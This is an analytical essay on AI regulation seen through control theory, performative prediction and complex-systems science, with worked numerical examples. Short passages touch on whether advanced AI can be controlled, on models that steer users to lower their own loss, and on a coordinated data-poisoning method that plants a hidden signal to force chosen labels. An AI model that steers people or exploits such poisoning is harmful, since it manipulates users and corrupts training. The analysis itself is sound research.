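In calendar time, when the delay is long, a controller can correct a deviation only if it would grow by a factor of at most about 2.7 during the delay if left uncorrected. With figures three months old, the controller cannot correct a fault that doubles faster than about once every nine weeks. Frequent updates matter only if they make the fault grow faster in calendar time. The continuous version of the problem has the same limit, and *Conditions for asymptotic stability of first order scalar differential-difference equation* (2022) states its stability condition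 for growth rates up to one divided by the delay.

Corrections must be small even when a deviation neither grows nor shrinks on its own (*a* = 1). In *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0*, Matsunaga quotes an exact result by Levin, Kuruklis and others that the correction must lie between 0 and 2cos(*d*π/(2*d* + 1)). At a delay of 438 updates, the upper limit is about 0.0036, so each correction must remove less than 0.4% of the deviation in the old figures.

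This assumes that the authority corrects at every update and that the deviation can grow without limit. Real faults eventually level off, so the equation describes their early growth but not their final size. Some loops, such as Zillow's, need no controller because *a* is below 1 and errors fade by themselves. A strong correction based on old figures could make even that loop oscillate.

An authority that knows *a* exactly can avoid the limit. It can calculate today's deviation by multiplying the old figure by *a* for each update since, while accounting for the corrections it made in the meantime. If it then bases its correction on this estimate, *k* = 0.7 again halves the deviation, however long the delay.

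The authority must predict accurately, because small errors in *a* compound. If it believes that *a* is 1.19 when it is 1.2, it will expect a deviation to grow 32-fold over twenty updates instead of 38-fold. Even complete knowledge of the system would not help with new disturbances. With a delay of five updates, a fault that appears today will be about 2.5 times as large by the time the authority can respond, and with a delay of twenty it will be 38 times as large. Only more recent data or slower growth would reduce that increase. Halting updates could slow the growth while the authority catches up, though users' habits may keep changing.

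### When the controller changes the system

The predicting authority assumes that *a* stays the same while it acts. *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* (Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) identifies this kind of assumption as hard to meet in AI. In classical control, the controller's signals do not change the mathematical description of the system. A thermostat, for example, does not change how well a room's walls hold heat. But when loan applicants learn how a lender scores them and adapt, this creates a feedback loop that did not exist when the data behind the lender's model were collected.

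Zhou and colleagues also change the controller's goals. Their model is a loop in which an AI system sends out information, such as credit decisions, and users respond with some randomness. After a delay, the system retrains on a filtered summary of those responses. They define two goals for this loop, taken from American civil-rights law.

Equal treatment requires that everyone get the same information in one pass through the loop, and the formal definition also requires every user's response to equal the same constant. Equal impact requires each user's average outcome over many passes to settle at a fixed value that is the same for everyone and does not depend on where the system started. Both definitions have weaker versions that compare only people who share some legitimate attribute, such as income.

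The goals can conflict. If a lender offers a $50,000 loan to everyone who has never defaulted, it treats them all alike, but people in a poorer group may default on that sum more often, and the lender will then refuse them year after year. If it instead offers each person three times their salary, it treats people differently, but more of the poorer borrowers may repay and build a good record.

Integral action, a common engineering method, can undermine equal impact. It corrects in proportion to the running total of past errors rather than to the latest error. Engineers like it because the running total keeps growing until the error is gone, whereas a proportional correction often settles slightly off target. An authority that tightens a rule every quarter until an industry meets its quota uses a rough form of integral action. Zhou and colleagues report that Fioravanti and others showed integral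 action can make long-run outcomes depend on the starting point, even when the aggregate is under control.

The reason is that a running total permanently retains its starting value. If two copies of the same system begin with different totals and then receive identical errors, the gap between their totals never closes. The proofs that everyone's long-run average is independent of where the system starts require such gaps to disappear over time.

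A hypothetical job site must attract 50 applications a week and can turn a dial that changes the wording of its advertisements. At setting 2, all 50 people in group A apply and nobody in group B does; at setting 8, the reverse happens. An integral controller turns the dial until the site gets 50 applications, then leaves it there because the error is zero. If the dial started near 2, group A gets the interviews permanently, and if it started near 8, group B does, even though the site meets its weekly target in both cases. A controller that responded only to the current error would return to the same setting whenever the error was zero, so the starting setting would not determine who gets the interviews in this way.

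Zhou and colleagues prove that a class of such loops has a single long-run pattern that the system approaches wherever it starts. Roughly, the system must be able to get from any part of its range to any other without getting stuck in a fixed cycle. They also simulated mortgage lending to 1,000 American households from 2002 to 2020, using incomes from census tables for Black, white and Asian households. The lender approved everyone for two years, then retrained its scorecard annually on income and past defaults. In five runs, the groups' average default rates fell towards a similar level.

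The simulation is an easy test because it drew each household's income afresh every year, so a refused loan could not lower anyone's later earnings. Lasting damage of that kind is probably the greatest threat to equal impact.

### Can the controller learn as it goes?

Control engineers have long used adaptive control for systems whose properties change. The controller estimates those properties from the system's responses and adjusts itself accordingly. In the delay example, the authority would add its own correction back to each new deviation and divide the sum by the previous deviation, which gives a new estimate of *a* at every update.

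This works best when the deviation is large and the ratio is therefore informative. Once the authority has brought the deviation close to zero, it is dividing one small, noisy number by another. The estimate may then drift unnoticed, leaving the controller badly tuned when the next real disturbance arrives.

Adaptive methods can also fail when the model leaves something out. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein (1985) took algorithms that had been proved stable and tested them on a system with fast behaviour that the proofs ignored. Certain oscillating inputs, or even a small constant disturbance, could make the algorithms unstable. Later designs reduce the danger by ignoring very small errors or by keeping the estimate within a plausible range. The second approach requires someone to know that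 range, which is hard for a product with no history.

The AI system is also learning, so the authority and the system adapt to each other. In a message to fellow control engineers, Chong described the AI control problem as one of "controlling controllers" and thought it not so different in principle from textbook problems. Yampolskiy (2020) quotes him in *On Controllability of AI* but concludes that advanced AI can't be fully controlled. Yampolskiy deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that improves itself, and accepts that partial control may be possible in some situations. His demand for complete safety makes sense where the risk is extinction, but an authority that wants to keep a chatbot's agreement rate within a few points of a target can accept a much weaker guarantee.

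*The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) is one of two designs from 2025 that apply control theory directly to AI. It describes six layers, from the choice of values up to a governance board. Continuous audits track fairness, users' autonomy, their mental workload and the clarity of explanations. Breaching a threshold, such as an illustrative minimum autonomy score of 0.8, triggers a response. Given the problem of delay, the design's most useful feature is that it responds at two speeds. Safeguards can immediately withhold an answer or limit the rate of use, while the board decides more slowly about retraining and rollbacks.

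The paper does not test the design. Its cases from hospitals, self-driving cars and public benefits are illustrations, and Basir says the design has no formal guarantees and leaves a reference implementation for future work. Basir writes the system's next state as a function of its present state, the interventions and outside disturbances, but does not specify the function. Until someone does, nobody can calculate whether the system is observable or how much delay it tolerates. As described earlier, the rollback rule restores the model, the interface and the operating policies, but not how much people rely on the system, which Basir also defines as part of the state.

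In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) proposes an Alignment Control Stack of ten layers, from computer hardware to society at large, and asks researchers to say at which layer each safety method acts. He argues that this would show when methods help or obstruct one another. Critics say large models are too complex for the mathematics of control theory. Perrier replies that control theory has tools for uncertain systems, and that even approximate models can provide useful bounds.

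Perrier's worked example, which he calls a toy model, connects two layers. In one, a training process adjusts an AI model's weights, with some random noise. In the other, a single score, such as toxicity, measures the model's behavior. He estimates the weights from the score with a Kalman filter, a standard method for inferring hidden quantities from noisy measurements, and claims that the filter and the controller are jointly optimal.

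The toy model has an observability problem because its weights stay constant unless something changes them, so even repeated measurements of the score reveal only one weighted sum of the weights. If the noise pushes the weights in more than one direction, uncertainty about the other combinations of weights grows without limit, and Perrier's equation for the steady-state filter has no solution. A controller that only had to regulate the score would not need this missing information. One that must also regulate the weights, as Perrier's does, would need measurements of more than the score. The example also lets the controller adjust every weight directly, which the developer can do but an outside authority cannot.

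### Several controllers with different information

For decades, engineers have studied systems with many controllers, so control theory is not inherently an argument for a single authority. Two classic results concern what information those controllers need to share.

Hans Witsenhausen published the more surprising result in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (1968). Two controllers try to remove a random deviation. The early controller measures the deviation exactly but incurs a penalty for every change it makes. The late controller can subtract any amount without penalty but has only a noisy measurement of what remains. Both aim to minimize the sum of the early controller's penalties and the square of the final deviation.

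If the controllers share their information, the problem is trivial. The early controller does nothing, the late one subtracts the known deviation, and the total penalty is zero. Without sharing, the problem is very hard. Witsenhausen proved that nonlinear rules can then do better than linear ones, which make each response proportional to what the controller sees. Many engineers would have expected linear rules to be best, since they are for a single controller that remembers everything.

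Later researchers often use a version in which the deviation has a typical size of 5, the blur has a typical size of 1, and the penalty for the early controller's change is 0.04 times the square of that change. The best linear rules give an average total penalty of 0.96. Suppose instead that the early controller moves every positive deviation to +5 and every negative one to −5. The late controller can easily tell these two values apart despite the blur, so it removes almost the whole deviation. The average total penalty falls to about 0.40, and more elaborate schemes have brought it below 0.17.

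The early controller's action also serves as a message to the later one. Similarly, a regulator that can't send its confidential files to a foreign counterpart can still issue a ruling blunt enough for the counterpart to understand. Sharing the files would work better, since the control cost in Witsenhausen's problem is zero when the later controller knows what the early one knows. Witsenhausen's controllers also have the same goal, which real overseers may not. Perrier suggests game theory for systems whose controllers want different things, but concedes the equations may be very hard to solve.

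Wang and Davison (1973), in *On the Stabilization of Decentralized Control Systems*, asked when separate controllers can stabilise a system if each uses only its own measurements and levers. A mode is a pattern in the system that grows or shrinks at its own rate, like the joint growth of excess and habit in the chatbot example. Wang and Davison called a mode fixed if its rate stays the same however strongly each controller responds to its own measurements. They proved that separate linear controllers with unchanging rules can stabilise the system if and only if every fixed mode shrinks.

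The simplest harmful case involves only two agencies. A research institute can measure a chatbot's excess agreement but has no power over the company, while a consumer regulator can order changes but can't detect the excess. If the excess grows by 20% per update and the institute can't pass any information to the regulator, no rules for the two agencies will stop the growth. A single body with the institute's measurements and the regulator's powers could stop it easily, and so could the two agencies if they could communicate.

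The line of communication need not be formal. If the institute publishes its results and the regulator reads them, the mode is no longer fixed, although the time this takes counts towards the delay. Even when information flows, local competence isn't always enough. Zhou and colleagues summarise research on networks in which each controller receives information only from its neighbours. Such a network can behave badly as a whole even when every part is stable on its own, and the best overall result may require information that no single controller has.

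Wang and Davison's test therefore depends on the connections between agencies rather than their number. For each fault that can grow, someone who can see it must be able to reach someone who can act on it. If a third agency had the same measurements as the institute but no way to communicate with the regulator, the excess would still grow by 20% per update.

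## When does a model that changes its own data settle, and who can steer it?

The chatbot example assumed a growth rate of 20% per update. The theory of performative prediction offers a way to calculate the growth rate for a model that a company keeps retraining on data the model has influenced.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that this need not happen. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) illustrate this later argument with a square in their survey *Performative Prediction*. The published prediction runs along the bottom and the outcome it causes runs up the side, both from 0 to 1. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where the prediction equals the outcome. This proves that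 an accurate public prediction exists, but it doesn't explain how to find one. In practice, companies usually retrain their models and hope to reach such a point.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in an earlier paper also titled *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this succeeds. They write θ for the numbers that define a model, such as its weights. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the data that would result from releasing model θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes these data are the same whichever model is released.

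The sensitivity ε limits how much the data can change. If two models differ by one unit, their data differ by at most ε units. (The distance between two sets of data is the least average distance by which someone would have to move the points in one to turn it into the other.)

Retraining means collecting data under the current model, finding the model with the lowest average loss on those data, and releasing it. The loss is a score that the company wants to make as low as possible. A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data it brings about. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point, wherever it starts, if

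ε < γ/β

Here γ measures how sharply the loss curves: its slope rises by at least γ for every unit that the model moves. The number β is the most that this slope can change when the data change by one unit. (The original theorem also applies β to changes in the model, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's version drops.)

The proof compares two models one unit apart. Their data differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Since the slope rises by at least γ per unit of change in the model, the best models for the two sets of data are at most εβ/γ apart. If that ratio is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together. The ratio is therefore an upper limit on the per-update growth factor that the chatbot's overseer had to know.

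Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the assumptions is dropped. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½, and 1 whenever it is lower. With retraining, the prediction then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) argues that such jumps in outcomes are common, because institutions often act on a cutoff. Public schools in Wisconsin, for instance, gave extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating was below a cutoff, and actual graduation rates jumped at that cutoff.

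Above the threshold, finding a single stable model can be so hard that no efficient general method is known. Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the company choose at random among several models. In the alternating example, it could use predictions of 0.49 and 0.51 equally often. The average squared error would be 0.260, compared with 0.250 on the same outcomes for the best single prediction in hindsight, 0.5, so there is almost no reason to switch. They prove that many common learning methods, including gradient descent with suitably small steps, produce a stable mixture if the company picks at random among all the versions so far. The proof holds for any ε. But the guarantee applies to the mixture, and an inspector who examines only the latest version may learn little about that mixture.

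### The gain from steering

Suppose a video platform predicts that a typical user will watch θ hours a day. The higher the prediction, the more prominently the platform displays its videos, and the user then watches 1 + εθ hours on average. The platform's loss is θ²/2 − θz, where z is the number of hours watched. For this loss, γ and β are both 1, so retraining converges if ε is below 1.

The best fit to any set of data is its mean, so each round of retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. If ε = 0.2 and θ starts at 0, the predictions are 1, 1.2, 1.24 and so on, and they settle at 1.25. If ε = 1.1, they are 1, 2.1, 3.31 and 4.64, and they keep growing until something outside the equation, such as the length of the day, stops them.

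Once the platform accounts for its own influence on the data, the stable point does not have the lowest loss. If θ changes the average of z, the loss becomes θ²/2 − θ(1 + εθ), which is lowest at θ ≈ 1.67 when ε = 0.2.

| ε | Retraining settles at | Lowest loss, counting the model's influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | no best point: higher is always better |
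| 1.1 | never settles | no best point: higher is always better |

When the platform predicts 1.25 hours, people watch 1.25 hours. When it predicts 1.67, they watch only 1.33, so it overestimates by a third of an hour. The second model predicts worse but has a lower loss, because the loss equals half the squared prediction error minus z²/2, where z is the hours watched. The second term lowers the loss when people watch more, whether or not the platform predicted it.

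Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split such a change in loss into learning, which means fitting current data better, and steering, which means moving people towards data that give a lower loss. On the data from the stable model, switching from 1.25 to 1.67 raises the loss from −0.781 to −0.694, so the model fits current data worse. The extra viewing then lowers the loss to −0.833. The net gain therefore comes entirely from steering, which also offsets the worse fit.

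If the platform cared only about squared error, its best model in this example would also be 1.25. But an accuracy target doesn't always remove the incentive. Perdomo and colleagues describe a biased coin whose chance of heads moves slightly with the forecast. For one choice of their constants, the stable model forecasts a 72.2% chance of heads and is exactly right. The model with the lowest squared error forecasts 75%, and the true chance is then 72.5%. That forecast is further off, but it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which lowers the squared error by more than the gap raises it. A system rewarded purely for accuracy can therefore gain by making people more predictable.

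Plain retraining does not account for the model's influence and moves towards the stable point. A company that tests versions on live users and keeps the one with the best results will probably move towards the other point, because those results include the effects of any steering by each version. Yandex's live test, for instance, could not separate music people liked better from music that kept them listening for other reasons.

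### Who has the power to steer?

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a firm can move people. An investigator chooses a group of users, a set of actions the firm could take, and a way to measure the distance between two records of a user's behaviour. For each action *f*, she compares what each user *u* does now, *z*(*u*), with what the same user would do under that action, *z*_f(*u*). Performative power is then

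*P* = the largest value, over all actions *f*, of the average expected distance between *z*(*u*) and *z*_f(*u*)

Suppose the video platform predicts 1.25 hours of viewing, with ε = 0.2, and could choose any prediction from 1 to 2 hours. Predicting 2 hours would change viewing the most, raising it from 1.25 hours to 1.4, so the platform's performative power *P* is 0.15 hours. A wider range of permitted actions would give a larger number, so a figure for *P* means little unless the investigator also states which actions she considered. An experiment on a single action can give a lower bound.

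Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, under suitable conditions, a firm can gain at most a constant times *P* from steering. A firm with no performative power can only fit its model to people as they are. They compare such a firm to a seller who has to accept the market price.

In Hardt and colleagues' model, a monopoly has the most performative power, personalisation increases that power, and outside options reduce it. If two firms offer services that are perfect substitutes, neither has any. This result depends on users being able to switch freely, and few people would consider a rival video service a perfect substitute when their history and subscriptions are on the old one.

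Users can steer as well, if they coordinate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a strategy in which a small group adds a rare signal to its data, such as a hidden watermark in a video, and pairs it with the label it wants the model to learn. If the group makes up a fraction α of the training data, and the signal occurs naturally in a fraction *r* of the rest, the strategy succeeds with probability at least

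1 − *r*(1 − α)/α

With α at 1% and *r* at 0.1%, that is about 90%. Gig workers might use this method to improve their pay, and a fraudster could use it too. The formula assumes that the firm fits its data perfectly and that members can choose their own labels, but weaker versions of the result relax both assumptions.

### Slow responses and several models

The basic theory assumes that people finish responding to one model before the company collects data for the next. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note that traffic may adjust to a navigation app within hours, while loan applicants can take years to learn how a lender's model works. For slow cases where the only data come from real use, they know of no practical way to find a good model quickly.

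*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the next data depend on the previous data as well as on the model, and finds conditions under which retraining still converges. Suppose that only a fifth of the video platform's users respond between one update and the next. With ε = 0.2, retraining still settles at 1.25, but each round closes 16% of the remaining gap instead of 80%. With ε = 1.1, the growth factor per update falls from 1.1 to 1.02. The predictions still diverge, but anyone comparing two consecutive versions would see a much smaller change. The paper also considers groups that learn about a new model at different speeds, in which case early data may mostly show how the best-informed people react.

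Several firms may also try to predict the same outcome. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, proved that such a system can be stable if the firms update their models cautiously, and can become unstable or even chaotic if they don't. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start lead to very different paths, so no one can forecast its path far ahead, even if they know its rules exactly.

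Platforms that share users can also fail to settle without any chaos. Suppose six platforms each have ε = 0.2 and their effects on the same users add up. Each would settle if it were alone, so an agency that tested them one at a time would pass all six. But their combined ε is 1.2, and if all of them retrain on the same viewing figures, their predictions grow without limit.

### What could an outside authority change?

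Most of this theory is written for developers. Hardt and colleagues discuss competition policy but call their remarks speculative, so applying the theory to an outside authority is largely inference. Judging from the mathematics, an authority could act on the data's sensitivity to the model, the frequency of retraining, the objective or the firms' market shares, and these would work quite differently.

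Lowering ε means weakening the link between a prediction and what happens to people. An authority might do this by limiting how much a lender can raise its interest rate when its model rates someone as risky, or how much a platform can promote videos with high predictions. Lowering ε to just below the threshold isn't enough, because at ε = 0.9 the video platform settles, but at 10 hours a day.

An authority would first have to know ε. Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that three successive models are enough to calculate it. In the example, the predictions went from 0 to 1 to 1.2, so ε is the second step divided by the first, or 0.2. Hardt notes that this method fails if people's responses change over time. If only a fifth of users respond to each update, the same calculation gives 0.84, about four times the true value, although it still correctly indicates that the loop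 will settle.

In the basic theory, limiting how often a company retrains its model doesn't change where the feedback loop ends up. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare releasing a new model after every data point with waiting to collect more data, and both approaches converge to the same stable point under the same condition. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) looks for methods that need few releases, which would suit an authority that wanted to inspect each release.

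When people respond slowly, the effect of limiting how often a model retrains depends on the sign of the feedback, ε. Suppose a fifth of users respond in each period. At ε = 1.1, a deviation grows by about 22% over ten periods if the model retrains every period, but by 9% if it retrains once every ten, so a limit would at least slow the growth. At ε = −1.1, as with a traffic forecast that drives people away from the recommended road, a service that retrains every period settles, because each update corrects the forecast before most drivers have reacted. If it waits until they have all reacted, it overshoots by more each time. An authority that forced such a service to update less often could therefore destabilize it.

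Changing the objective is more direct. Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions to the loss, which makes retraining converge even when feedback is strong. With ε = 1.1 and a penalty of θ²/4, the video platform settles at a prediction of 2.5. The penalty makes this prediction too low, since users would then watch 3.75 hours. Hardt's theorem also requires some part of the outcome, such as a video's intrinsic quality, to be independent of the model. If feedback is equally strong for every video, the penalised model ranks videos by that quality.

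If feedback is stronger for some videos than for others, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose that without promotion people would watch one video for 1 hour, with ε = 0.2, and another for 0.8 hours, with ε = 0.5. By Hardt's formula, with no penalty, retraining settles on predictions of 1.25 for the first and 1.6 for the second. The video that responds more to promotion ranks first, and the data are consistent with that ranking. A penalty alone doesn't remove this bias, although a large enough one would reverse the order in this case. An authority could also object to the part of the loss that rewards extra viewing, but the coin example suggests that a rule to optimise only for accuracy would not always be enough.

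Reducing a firm's market share weakens its incentive to steer. Suppose viewing depends on the average prediction of several equal platforms, with a total ε of 0.2, and each platform takes account of its own influence. One platform would choose 1.67, two would choose 1.43 and ten would choose 1.28, which is close to the stable point. But if the total ε is 1.1 and the platforms simply retrain, splitting one firm into ten changes nothing, because the ten models together influence people as much as the single one did. Competition policy can therefore reduce deliberate steering without stopping a runaway loop, so somebody would still have to monitor the total ε.

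### Stable and harmful

A stable point can be bad for the people it affects, and even for the firm. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, point out that retraining may converge to the model with the highest loss. This happens in the video example if people watch nothing without promotion and ε is 0.6. Retraining then settles at a prediction of 0, though any other prediction would give the platform a lower loss.

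Their example from medicine is more serious. A model predicts that a patient will probably die, so doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and move to supportive care, and the patient dies. The death goes into the training data as a correct prediction. Such a model could be stable and very accurate while causing the deaths of people who might have lived. An authority that checked only whether predictions matched outcomes would find nothing wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never count against it. To discover the harm, someone would need to know what happens to similar patients whose doctors don't act on the prediction.

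Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable point and the best point are close together when ε is small and the loss is sharply curved. But "best" means lowest loss, so if the loss leaves out what matters to patients or viewers, both points may be harmful even when they are close together.

It is also hard to tell whether a real system meets the theorem's conditions. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no one who has recorded a real distribution map. Doing so would mean releasing many models and waiting for people to respond to each one. Most experiments instead add an assumed reaction to a fixed set of real data. Perdomo and colleagues' simulation, for example, used real credit records but an invented rule for how applicants changed their behaviour. The Zillow study comes closer, since its figure for how strongly estimates move asking prices is roughly a field measurement of ε.

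Large language models fit the original theorem badly because their loss does not curve upwards everywhere as a function of their weights. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a later version that places the conditions on a model's outputs, which neural networks can satisfy more easily. Hardt applies his approach to language models trained on a mixture of real and generated text, and his conclusions agree with the finding that keeping real data prevents collapse. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) extends the framework to language models that help produce their own training data, and treats estimating the sensitivity as a central task because it is not known in advance. An outsider could not calculate the sensitivity from OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

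## What follows for regulators if AI is a complex adaptive system?

One equation was enough to describe the video platform because all its users responded in the same simple way. Writers who treat AI as a complex adaptive system doubt that a regulator will ever have such an equation for a real product, because its users influence one another, rivals copy it, and firms reorganize their businesses around the law. These writers disagree about what a regulator should do instead. Some want it to act sooner and on weaker evidence. Others think that nobody can control such a system, and that regulators can only intervene and observe the results.

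*Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) recommends that regulators have the means to intervene early and on a large scale, and that their rules change as conditions change. When harm could spread quickly from one system to others, it recommends that regulators act on less complete evidence than usual. The paper doesn't specify which body should hold these powers or ask for a single regulator, but whoever holds them would need the staff, data and legal authority to use them.

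### How much of the premise comes from AI?

The strongest evidence concerns training. As developers increase computing power, data and model size, a model's loss falls along a smooth curve that they can forecast, but they find it much harder to forecast which tasks the model will be able to do. Kolt and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3, which in late 2024 solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. Earlier models had solved 2%, and the mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain beyond AI for several years.

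This result shows that a well-qualified forecaster was wrong. Kolt and colleagues go further and compare the arrival of new abilities to water freezing at a certain temperature. LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues acknowledge in *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI* (2024) that other researchers doubt abilities appear so suddenly. All-or-nothing scoring can make gradual progress look like a jump. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. A regulator who tracked accuracy on single steps would have some warning.

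Experiments also provide evidence that faults spread. Kolt and colleagues cite studies in which models that produced insecure code also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects, and in which an attack on one model succeeded against similar ones. Many products now share the same underlying model, so a single fault could appear in all of them at once. The larger cascades in the paper are either hypothetical, like the malfunctioning wastewater plant, or don't involve AI, like the power cuts that cause internet outages and then more power cuts. The paper bases its argument about timing on a pandemic.

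### Acting before the evidence is in

Courts often ask whether a restriction is proportionate to the harm it prevents. Malcai and Shur-Ofry (2021), in *Using Complexity to Calibrate Legal Response to Covid-19*, proposed that when harm grows exponentially, strict measures may be easier to justify early, when the harm is least visible. The United Kingdom had 13 confirmed Covid-19 cases on 24 February 2020, 677 two weeks later and 12,647 two weeks after that. Closing the border on the first date could have helped contain the disease, but by the last date a few more infected travellers would have made little difference.

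Kolt and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI, arguing that the harm from delay often multiplies, while the burden of early safeguards often only adds up.

Suppose a harm starts at 1 unit and doubles every month, reaching 4 units at month 2 and 64 at month 6. A restriction would stop the growth but impose a burden of 2.5 units a month. At month 6 the regulator will learn for certain whether the threat is real, and will lift the restriction if it isn't. Restricting at month 2 instead of month 6 adds 10 units of burden but prevents 60 units of harm if the threat is real. Early action is therefore worthwhile if the probability of a real threat is above 10/60, or one in six.

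The answer depends heavily on when the evidence arrives.

| Conclusive evidence arrives | Extra cost of acting at month 2 | Harm avoided if the threat is real | Acting at month 2 pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 63% |
| Month 4 | 5 | 12 | 42% |
| Month 6 | 10 | 60 | 17% |
| Month 8 | 15 | 252 | 6% |

If a decisive test takes only a month, the authority should usually wait for it. In one of Kolt and colleagues' examples, regulators tighten safety standards based on interim results from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). When the final results are a few weeks away, waiting for them adds little risk unless the harm doubles within days.

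Growth also levels off eventually, since a product has a limited number of users. If the harm stops at 12 units, waiting until month 6 adds only 8, which is less than the 10 that waiting saves, so early action isn't worthwhile even if the threat is certain. If the harm stops at 24, early action is worthwhile only when the probability of the threat is above one half. The authority can't tell these cases apart at month 2, because the harm has grown from 1 to 2 to 4 in each. If it considers a ceiling of 12 and growth to 64 equally likely, early action prevents 34 units on average when the threat is real, and is worthwhile above a probability of 29%. An unknown ceiling therefore weakens the case for acting early but doesn't remove it.

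Lock-in is more harmful. Suppose the authority can't lift the restriction, and firms must comply for five years at a total cost of 150. If the threat is real, early action still gains 50, since firms would have needed the restriction anyway. If it isn't, early action wastes 150. Early action is now worthwhile only if the probability that the threat is real is above 75%.

A hasty rule may even add to the harm. LaForge and colleagues warn that policymakers could panic about a new AI function and regulate it in a way that locks in its more dangerous aspects. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a rule does this and adds 100 units of harm. Early action then has an expected loss of 30 units instead of 10, and even a restriction that the authority can lift is worthwhile only above a probability of one half. But waiting can also lock in risks. In the Collingridge dilemma, which LaForge and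 colleagues also describe, a technology's full risks may become a political priority only after society depends on it too much to change course.

Kolt and colleagues suggest that the case for intervening may weaken over time, but doubling alone doesn't imply this. Stopping the next doubling prevents 4 units at month 2 and 64 at month 6, so a late intervention can achieve more than an early one. The case weakens only if the measure stops working, as a border closure does once the disease is everywhere inside the country. A pre-release review also stops working once anyone can download the model, because copies stay in circulation whatever a reviewer finds later. An order to roll back a model remains more effective if the model runs only on the developer's servers.

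Malcai and Shur-Ofry's most useful lesson for AI may be that evidence gathered under one set of conditions can mislead regulators about another. A study of more than 3,000 people who trained at a gym in Oslo in May 2020 found no infections, and it was later presented to Israel's parliament as evidence that gyms were safe. But Oslo had almost no new cases at the time, so there was hardly anyone to catch COVID-19 from. Similarly, a small trial of a navigation app can't reveal traffic jams that appear only when most drivers use it.

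### Rules that an authority can revise

In the lock-in example, the threshold rises from 17% to 75% only because the authority can't lift its restriction. An authority needs less evidence to adopt a rule that is easier to undo. This is a practical reason for adaptive governance, in which lawmakers write rules that an authority can revise as it learns about their effects. Kolt and colleagues take the idea from environmental and climate policy, and want regulators to keep gathering information about what AI systems can do and how people use them.

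Kolt and colleagues looked at several prominent AI frameworks and found that they include ways to change the rules but don't state what information should trigger a change. They think this has advantages, because detailed rules can't anticipate every case. The lack of a stated trigger also weakens the protection against lock-in, since a regulator can keep a useless restriction indefinitely or drop a useful one for political reasons. An expiry date would force a decision, although it might end a restriction that was working. Kolt and colleagues leave thresholds for particular settings to later work, so they don't yet tell a regulator how much evidence is enough.

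### Regulation as a disturbance

In the white paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) doubts that better information would fix the usual approach, risk-based regulation. Such regulation, including the European Union's AI Act, sorts AI systems into categories and imposes stricter duties on the riskier ones. Firms then redesign their systems around the categories. Paz therefore calls regulation a perturbation, a push that changes a system in ways the regulator can't fully predict. He thinks finer categories can't solve this problem, because they still treat risk as a fixed property of a product when it comes from how people, firms and products interact.

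His main example is a regulator that requires bias audits for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring. A firm responds by splitting its system into an automatic filter, a recommender, a human reviewer and a later check. The combined system still discriminates, even though no single part breaks the rules.

For example, suppose an auditor accepts any component that passes applicants from group B at 80% or more of the rate for group A. If each of the four components passes group B at 85% of the rate for group A, the auditor accepts all four. Together, however, they pass group B at 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 52%, of the rate for group A.

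This supports only part of Paz's conclusion. An auditor who compared the people who applied with the people who got jobs would find the 52% without knowing how the four components interact. A rule about the whole hiring process could therefore succeed where a rule about each component fails, and widening the category would be an improvement. Paz himself recommends monitoring outcomes across the whole system. To show that no refinement can work, he would need evidence that firms evade rules about outcomes as easily as rules about components. He says regulators have met this pattern repeatedly but describes no actual case.

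Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, looks for that evidence in universities, using long-term records from engineering degrees to argue that students drop out because of how courses, rules and outside shocks combine. A teachers' strike, for example, can lead students to drop out permanently if a rigid sequence of courses makes it hard to catch up. Paz claims that the likeness to AI is more than an analogy because both systems have feedback, adapting participants, disproportionate effects, patterns that no single part explains, and paths that are hard to reverse. But financial markets and forests have these properties too, and a regulator can't predict from them how strongly AI firms will react to a particular rule. Paz concedes that comparable data on AI governance are largely absent.

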